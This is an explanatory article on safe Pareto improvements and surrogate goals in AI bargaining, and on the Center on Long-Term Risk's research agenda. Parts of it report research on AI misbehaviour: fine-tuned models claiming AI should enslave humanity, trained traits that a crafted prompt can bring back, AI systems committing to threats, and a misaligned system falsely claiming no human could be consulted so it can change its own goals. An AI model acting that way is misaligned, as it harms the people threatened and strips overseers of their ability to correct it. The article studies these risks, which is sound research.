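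A takes little risk by offering B this fallback, because B could have had 0 anyway by giving in completely. If A instead offered a fallback worth 20 to each, B would turn down any deal worth less than 20 to B, including some it might otherwise have accepted. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that under certain beliefs, rational agents will not go beyond the lower fallback, even though both would be better off if they did.

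In general, the result guarantees each agent at least what it would get in the efficient outcome it likes least. In this example, no agent ends up worse off than if it had conceded fully. If two nuclear powers would both rather give in than be annihilated, the guarantee rules out annihilation. In some cases it also secures a decent deal. In another of the paper's examples, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. One slot is worth 3 to the first assistant's employer and 1 to the second's, another is worth 1 to the first employer and 3 to the second, and the last is worth 1 to each. If both assistants insist on their favourite slot, they fall back on the last one, and each employer gets 1, as much as if its assistant had given in.

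A program's offers must depend on the other program. In the territory dispute, suppose B's program would have accepted a fallback that gives A 30 and B −10, which B still prefers to war. If A's program also offered 0 each regardless of B's program, the shared rule might select that instead, and A would get 0 instead of 30. So A's program first works out what B's program would otherwise accept, then adds only fallbacks that leave A at least as well off.

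The economist Matthew Rabin had already shown that negotiators can secure this minimum in equilibrium, when they know each other's strategies. DiGiovanni and colleagues do not assume equilibrium, so their result holds even if each agent is wrong about what the other will demand, as A and B were when both demanded 60. Few other guarantees apply to such miscoordination.

### What agents have to believe

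The guarantee does depend on other beliefs. In the model, both agents know each other's payoffs, submit their programs at the same time, and can check exactly how the other program would have responded to a different one. They must also be certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. If A expects B to demand more from any agent that accepts fallbacks, A may prefer not to accept any.

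DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that B would have no reason to punish A in this way, because A has not offered anything better for B than full concession. The researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out a weakness in this argument. If A offers the fallback to every renegotiation program, B has little to lose by taking a harder line in the renegotiation, because it still gets the fallback if that fails. *Update for readers* accepts the criticism and suggests that A make the offer only to programs that don't take a harder line because of it. B would then lose the fallback if it punished A. The note describes this fix as promising but not certain to work.

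Even with the repair, B might respond only to a rough fact about A, such as whether A uses SPIs at all, and demand more from every agent that does. B may have reason to do this because, as in commitment races, an agent that responds to every detail of its opponent's program can be easier to exploit. DiGiovanni lists this possibility as an objection he still has to answer.

The low fallback also reduces moral hazard, though it doesn't remove it. In the earlier choice between demanding 50 and gambling on 80, if a clash means a war worth −50 to A, gambling is better for A only if the probability that B will demand 20 is at least 0.77. That threshold falls to 0.625 with a fallback worth 0, and to 0.25 with the fallback of 40. The parties therefore face a trade-off, because the more a fallback reduces the harm from a clash, the more it encourages them to risk one.

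The assumption that both agents submit their programs at the same time may matter less. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the main argument doesn't seem to depend on it, though he hasn't confirmed this yet. The published result does not cover cases where one agent can announce its commitment first, which may let it influence what the other commits to.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

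Surrogate goals and renegotiation programs require parties to inspect how one another's agents make decisions, which may be impossible when the decision-maker is a human leader or a neural network. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for SPIs that rely only on promises whose breach would be visible afterwards. Courts could enforce such promises, or the parties could keep them to protect their reputations.

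In the main example, melting ice opens a seaway between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by diplomatic announcement or by sending its navy. If both announce, they share control and get 2 each. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they fight a war and get −10 each. Each country expects to get about 5, but they can get at most 7 in total, so no single deal will satisfy both.

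The countries can instead play a "token game". They first promise to hold a particular lottery over real actions for each possible result. Each then writes "navy" or "announce" on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over together. The lotteries include some actions that neither country would otherwise choose. For example, one country can claim the entire seaway with its navy while the other claims it only by announcement, which is worth 8 to the first and −1 to the second. A lottery that gives one country the better role two times in three is worth 5 to that country and 2 to the other.

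| What the countries write | Payoffs in the original dispute | Average payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both "announce" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One "navy", one "announce" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the original plus 2. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld's table gives −5.5 for the last row, but their formula gives −4, as does a lottery with equal chances of war and shared control.) Since the two games differ only in scale, the countries should write down whatever they would have done in the original dispute. Each then does at least as well as it would have in that dispute.

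The token game also avoids the moral hazard described above, at least once the dispute is under way. In the original dispute, a country does better by sending the navy if the probability that the other country will announce is above 10/13, or about 77 percent. The threshold for writing "navy" in the token game is the same, because a clash does less harm but the rewards for winning shrink in proportion.

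But the promises have to be strong. A country that draws the worse role in the lottery is supposed to accept a payoff of −1. If it broke its promise and claimed only the disputed part, it would get 10, because its rival's larger claim would provoke international outrage. A court could punish a company for such a breach, but powerful states or AI systems may not be subject to any court.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study simpler promises not to use certain options, which they call disarmament. These promises are easy to understand, but deciding whether a game has an SPI of this kind is NP-complete. Computers can find token games with lotteries much more quickly. If the parties can credibly reveal what they would have done, they can also promise to replace any wasteful outcome with a better one, so an SPI exists whenever reasonable play could be wasteful.

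Kovarik's objection still applies to decisions made before the token game begins. Suppose each country could avoid the dispute and get 2. In the equilibrium where both countries choose at random, the original dispute is worth only about 1.5 to each, so they would avoid it. The token game is worth about 2.9, so they would take part and accept nearly a 3 percent chance of a real war. Both countries gain on average, but anyone else the war would harm now faces a new risk.

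## The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda since 2020

Caspar Oesterheld was working at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2016 when he proposed surrogate goals, and much of the later research on SPIs has come from there. CLR is a charity based in London. According to its *Transparency* page, it began as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity that ceased operations in 2025. CLR aims to reduce s-risks from advanced AI, meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. It counts suffering as astronomical only if the amount is large compared with the suffering we should expect in the future anyway.

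### Why a charity concerned with suffering studies bargaining

An AI system that doesn't care about people might kill them to get resources, but it would usually gain nothing by making them suffer, though threats can give it a reason to. Suppose A cares about the welfare of others and B does not. B can demand resources from A and threaten to cause vast suffering if A refuses. If B has bound itself to carry out the threat and A has bound itself never to give in, the suffering happens even though neither wanted it. This is the same as the threat against A's factory in the previous section, except that the harm falls on third parties.

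In a 2021 overview of its research, the Center on Long-Term Risk ranked several risks of deliberately caused suffering among the largest s-risks in expectation. It also thought catastrophic conflict between AI systems was more likely than many people working on the long-term future believe. The Center did not argue for this at length in the overview, and it acknowledged that some very smart people disagree.

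People who give suffering no special weight can still have reasons to prevent such conflict, because it could cause human extinction or waste resources that would otherwise have improved the future. But CLR accepts that the case for its work is clearer for people who prioritize reducing suffering. Someone mainly worried about extinction might do better to work on alignment, since an AI system indifferent to people could kill them even if no bargaining failed.

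### Power, credibility and peaceful bargaining

Clifton's 2020 agenda, which set the direction for CLR's research, concerns "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It covers both conflicts between AI agents and conflicts between people who use powerful but narrow AI tools. The agenda has six parts.

The part on strategy and governance covers how power will be distributed when such AI arrives, and which distributions are safest. Clifton suspected that this question has no simple answer, given how much scholars of international relations have written about the safety of different balances of power. Concentrating power may seem safer because a single dominant actor would have nobody left to fight, but helping one actor get ahead could also set off an arms race.

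Clifton saw a similar difficulty with transparency. It may let a country discover a rival's doomsday device before it is ready. But the device is useful for making threats only if others can see it, so transparency also gives the rival a reason to build one. He suggested studying real inspection schemes, such as the Treaty on Open Skies, under which member states let one another fly over their territory to monitor military activity.

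CLR later looked at whether AI developers could voluntarily agree on bargaining standards for their systems. A 2021 study listed on CLR's *Research* page found few historical cases of private actors coordinating by themselves to reduce the risks of a technology, which is a discouraging precedent for voluntary standards.

The part on credibility covers which promises and threats others will believe once agents can rewrite themselves, build successors and inspect one another. Clifton observed that human law supports only some commitments. Courts enforce contracts, but a person who makes a threat usually can't ask to be locked up if they fail to carry it out. AI systems might be able to bind themselves to both contracts and threats, so he asked what would happen in a society where anyone could make any commitment. The main result that followed was DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem on parties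 that reveal their secrets only to those already bound by a commitment.

The third part is a search for peaceful bargaining strategies, which rational agents would prefer to strategies that lead to destructive conflict. One candidate was surrogate goals, which Clifton noted in 2020 had received little discussion. The research on SPIs described in the previous section grew out of this idea.

Another candidate was collaborative game specification, in which agents agree on an explicit model of their situation before they bargain. The model lists their options, payoffs and the probabilities of facts that one side can't observe. CLR hoped this would help agents who start from different beliefs. Suppose B threatens to destroy something worth 100 to A unless A pays 30. A should refuse if it thinks there is less than a 30 percent chance that B is serious. If A puts the chance at 20 percent but B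 is serious, A refuses and loses 100. More evidence may not correct A's estimate, because B would try to look serious even if it were bluffing.

If both agents accepted a model in which threats like B's are serious 60 percent of the time, A would expect to lose 60 by refusing, so it would pay. But B gains from a model that makes its threats look credible, and A from one that makes them look empty, so they may argue about the model as hard as they would have about the payment. CLR also acknowledged that agreeing on a model does not stop agents from making incompatible commitments.

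### Learning agents, human overseers and theories of rationality

The part of Clifton's agenda on contemporary AI architectures covers what researchers can learn from existing machine learning methods. In *Towards cooperation in learning games* (2020), Clifton and Maxime Riché built agents that learn to maximise an agreed measure of total welfare and punish a counterpart that seems to depart from the plan. The agents cooperated with copies of themselves in two test games and mostly avoided exploitation by others. In the 2021 overview, the Center on Long-Term Risk said the algorithm had little practical use and valued the paper mainly for the strategic problems it brought out.

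The same line of work produced the experiments on normative disagreement, in which agents trained on different standards of fairness failed to cooperate. Researchers often evaluate a learning algorithm by testing an agent with partners from its own training run. CLR argued, with support from these experiments, that researchers should also test the agent with partners from separate runs, because agents from different companies will not have trained together.

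For the part on humans in the loop, Clifton wanted to better understand how people bargain when they control or oversee an AI system, and how they bargain against one. This part seems to have led to the least research at CLR. Its main products are an essay on when consulting human overseers would fail to prevent a conflict, and internal work on a manual to help overseers avoid high-stakes mistakes.

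The last part, on the foundations of rational agency, asks how agents with limited computing power should make decisions, and whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), by James Bell, Linda Linsefors and colleagues, studies agents whose rewards depend on what others predict they will do. It considers a common type of reinforcement learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each action from experience, and proves that such an agent can settle only on a policy whose actions are best given that others expect that policy.

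This could prevent cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an opponent cooperates whenever it predicts that the learner will usually cooperate. A learner that usually cooperates gets 3 when it cooperates and 5 on the rare occasions when it defects, because the opponent still expects cooperation. It therefore learns to defect. The opponent comes to predict this and defects too, so both get 1. An agent that understood how its own policy affects the prediction would have kept cooperating.

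*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), by Nicolas Macé, Clifton and Sylvester Kollin, deals with agents that have not thought of every relevant possibility. The updateless agents described earlier follow the policy they would have chosen before learning anything, so one that had never heard of SPIs could stick to a policy that rules them out.

### Cooperative AI and ARCHES

Two other research agendas from 2020 raised similar questions for different reasons, and CLR cited both as evidence that research on cooperation matters to people who are not focused on s-risks. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* is about helping people and machines achieve more together, in everyday settings as well as in crises. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, starts from the risk of human extinction and considers situations in which many people rely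 on many AI systems.

Cooperative AI and CLR have different priorities because their motives differ. A new training method that raised the share of worthwhile sales that agents complete from 94 to 97 percent would be a success for Cooperative AI but would do little for CLR. CLR cares most about making the worst failed bargains harmless, which a surrogate goal might do even if the number of failures stayed the same.

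CLR has argued that its narrower aim should be easier to achieve, because preventing catastrophic conflict is only one of the broader programmes' goals. The 2021 overview also gives two reasons to doubt this: the best way to prevent such conflict might be to work on cooperation in general, and stopping a misaligned AI system from fighting may be harder than preventing the misalignment.

The programmes overlap. Allan Dafoe, the first author of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, also worked on the normative disagreement experiments, and the Cooperative AI Foundation has helped fund CLR's research on spite.

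### The turn to language models in 2025

Clifton stepped down as CLR's executive director in January 2025. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor became research director. Taylor left in August, and Niels Warncke now leads the empirical research.

Taylor and Cook wanted the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) to work more closely with AI companies and government AI safety institutes, because they expected many useful technical measures to depend on those organizations. In CLR's *2025 Plans*, they proposed building a reputation through experiments on language models. They chose to study how models develop different personas. The other two subjects they listed were how models behave in long interactions with one another, including negotiations, and how to get AI assistants to help with strategy research.

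The Center on Long-Term Risk uses "persona" to mean a bundle of traits that tend to occur together. It is interested in malicious traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. These matter for bargaining because an agent that wants the other side to lose will accept fewer deals. If such traits come in bundles, training that encourages one kind of bad behaviour might also unintentionally make a model spiteful.

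*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues, including CLR researchers, gives some evidence that traits can spread in this way. The researchers trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. Some of the models then claimed that AI should enslave humanity and gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Models did not do this when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The effect therefore seems to depend more on what writing the code implies about the writer than on the code itself.

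CLR also led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and they leave it out when people use the model. The model then shows much less of the trait, but CLR later found that prompts similar to the training instruction can still bring it out. In a negotiation, an opponent might send such a prompt on purpose.

None of these experiments tested bargaining, so they don't show that a model with a malicious persona would turn down good deals. An unpublished project by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) comes closer. CLR reported that it had trained models on constant-sum games, in which one player can gain only if another loses, to see whether they became spiteful elsewhere. A model that learned from such games to hurt its opponent might do the same where both sides could gain. In mid-2026, CLR decided to focus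 its persona research on malevolent ones.

### Keeping SPIs possible

CLR's other current agenda is on SPIs. At the end of 2025, CLR planned to turn its ideas about SPIs into practical requests to AI companies. It discussed its proposals with outside researchers at a workshop in February 2026. According to CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the researchers stressed the need for clearer concepts and for tests of whether models do things that are unambiguously bad.

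The agenda that DiGiovanni published in April is therefore cautious. Its goal is to stop early mistakes from making SPIs impossible later, and it calls for AI companies to keep the option open where they can do so easily. Its three workstreams are evaluating models, conceptual research, and preparing for AI systems to do some of that research.

The conceptual research covers how the option could be lost. Other parties might lose their reason to agree to an SPI. For instance, a company that waited too long to give its AI system a surrogate goal might be unable to correct the mistake, because of the timing problem described earlier. DiGiovanni also wants to know whether surrogate goals would need less verification than renegotiation programs, because the other party might only have to confirm that the AI system's goals had changed.

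Alternatively, an AI system might lose the ability to carry out an SPI. DiGiovanni gives the example of a developer that forbids its AI system to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving system could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception that would let the system adopt surrogate goals when it cannot consult people. The exception might be harder to write safely than he implies, since a misaligned system could claim that nobody was available or that a harmful new goal was a surrogate goal.

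DiGiovanni hopes to turn such scenarios into a short checklist for AI systems and the people who oversee them. He would drop the checklist if the main danger turned out to be commitment races, which a checklist could do little to stop, or if telling developers about SPIs were enough. He also plans to explain the problem to technical staff at AI companies and suggest easy measures, such as including good material about SPIs in training data.

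The workstream on AI-assisted research is meant for questions that are too hard or not urgent enough for CLR's researchers to answer now. DiGiovanni has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background. CLR is building a benchmark that asks models to find mistakes in claims about SPIs, separate important objections from irrelevant ones, and reproduce CLR's unpublished results. The benchmark should show which tasks CLR can safely delegate to models. Safe delegation is difficult in large part because people can't quickly check whether a conceptual argument is correct.

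By default, CLR plans to keep the benchmark private, because AI companies could use it to train models to reason better in general. DiGiovanni is less worried that a misaligned model would sabotage the research, since SPIs are supposed to benefit misaligned agents as well.

### Testing models for commitments that rule out SPIs

The evaluations test for several kinds of failure. A model might recommend a commitment that rules out SPIs, or fail to suggest an SPI where one would clearly help. It might misunderstand what an SPI is, reason about one incorrectly, or treat disputed questions as settled. It might also make an important commitment without first looking for alternatives, despite having the time and tools to do so.

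For example, a user might ask a model to write permanent instructions that forbid a negotiating agent from accepting less than 60 percent of a disputed resource. A careful model would point out that the other side might do the same, and would suggest agreeing on a less harmful fallback before committing to anything. Under the agenda, a model that wrote the instructions without comment would fail the test, even though the user specifically asked for the commitment.

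It can be hard to tell a mistake from a reasonable gamble. As the demand game showed, a model that recommends an irrevocable demand may have reasoned correctly. CLR therefore concentrates on clear mistakes and does not judge a model's overall bargaining style. It also worries that training a model to bargain differently could have harmful side effects.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes how he would begin this work and what he thinks should count as an unambiguous failure. The Center on Long-Term Risk's summer update mentions a brief report on its first tests of whether models were willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. The update gives no failure rates. The tests so far mainly serve to develop a method, and they are weak evidence of how often models make such mistakes.

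DiGiovanni expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, so measuring them will take large samples. If a model fails on 1 percent of prompts, a test with 100 prompts has about a 37 percent chance of finding no failures. He plans to move from simple conversations to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and then to more elaborate simulations, such as a version of the board game Diplomacy.

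### Could more capable AI systems solve the problem themselves?

One objection to CLR's work, as described earlier, is that people should leave the study of bargaining to aligned AI assistants or other more capable systems. In 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk gave several reasons to start anyway:

- Alignment might fail at an early stage, so that people never have trustworthy assistants to ask.
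- Early aligned systems would have to bargain with one another over the design of their successors, and could lock in bad ways of bargaining.
- Competition might push developers to build highly capable systems directly, without using weaker ones to help align them.
- Events might move too quickly for anyone to work out solutions at the time.

The point about successors seems the strongest because it applies even if alignment succeeds. It also explains why the 2026 agenda emphasizes early mistakes so heavily.

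DiGiovanni concedes that AI systems will probably use SPIs by default, which limits how much good CLR can do by working on them. Suppose AI systems would have a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic conflict without SPIs, and a 90 percent chance of adopting an SPI that prevents it. The remaining risk is 0.5 percent, which is the most that even a perfect programme could eliminate. DiGiovanni argues that the stakes are high enough to justify working towards a small reduction. That seems reasonable for a small research group, as long as its work does not make conflict more likely in some other way.

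### Could better commitments lead to more threats?

SPIs usually need commitments that others can trust, and the technology that makes such commitments possible could also make threats more credible. If B can verify that A has adopted a surrogate goal, A can probably also verify that B has locked in a demand or bound itself to carry out a threat.

DiGiovanni responds by proposing to speed up cooperative commitments relative to dangerous ones, but nobody has shown how to build tools that can verify surrogate goals without also verifying threats. He also points out that SPIs can leave each side's demands unchanged, though the moral hazard described earlier may undermine this. The objection is weaker against the modest requests in the 2026 agenda, because a developer can avoid ruling out SPIs without improving anyone's ability to make commitments.

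### Weak evidence and a small staff

It is also unclear whether tests of today's models reveal much about future ones. In the repeated prisoner's dilemmas described earlier, cooperation rates varied greatly between models from the same company, and bargaining behaviour could be just as unstable. DiGiovanni acknowledges this problem, but he expects to learn from repeating the tests as models change, and thinks that concrete examples will help when CLR talks to safety teams at AI companies. If the results are uninformative, he plans to put more effort into the other two workstreams.

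CLR has few people to do this work. In its 2026 update, it said that "very limited capacity" had held back progress on SPIs. Of its eight summer research fellows that year, six worked on personas and one on SPIs. In August it ran a four-week online course on SPIs, partly to find people it might hire. The staff shortage also makes the work harder to check independently, since the same few people wrote much of the published theory. The February workshop changed CLR's plans, which suggests that outside criticism can influence its research.

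DiGiovanni has since outlined provisional plans for SPI research in 2027. He intends to keep asking experts for feedback and would not be surprised if CLR's priorities changed. Why an agent would agree to an SPI is still an open question. Besides the problems of moral hazard and SPI selection described earlier, a 2026 CLR essay discusses the possibility that an agent will refuse to take part because refusing makes it look more aggressive.
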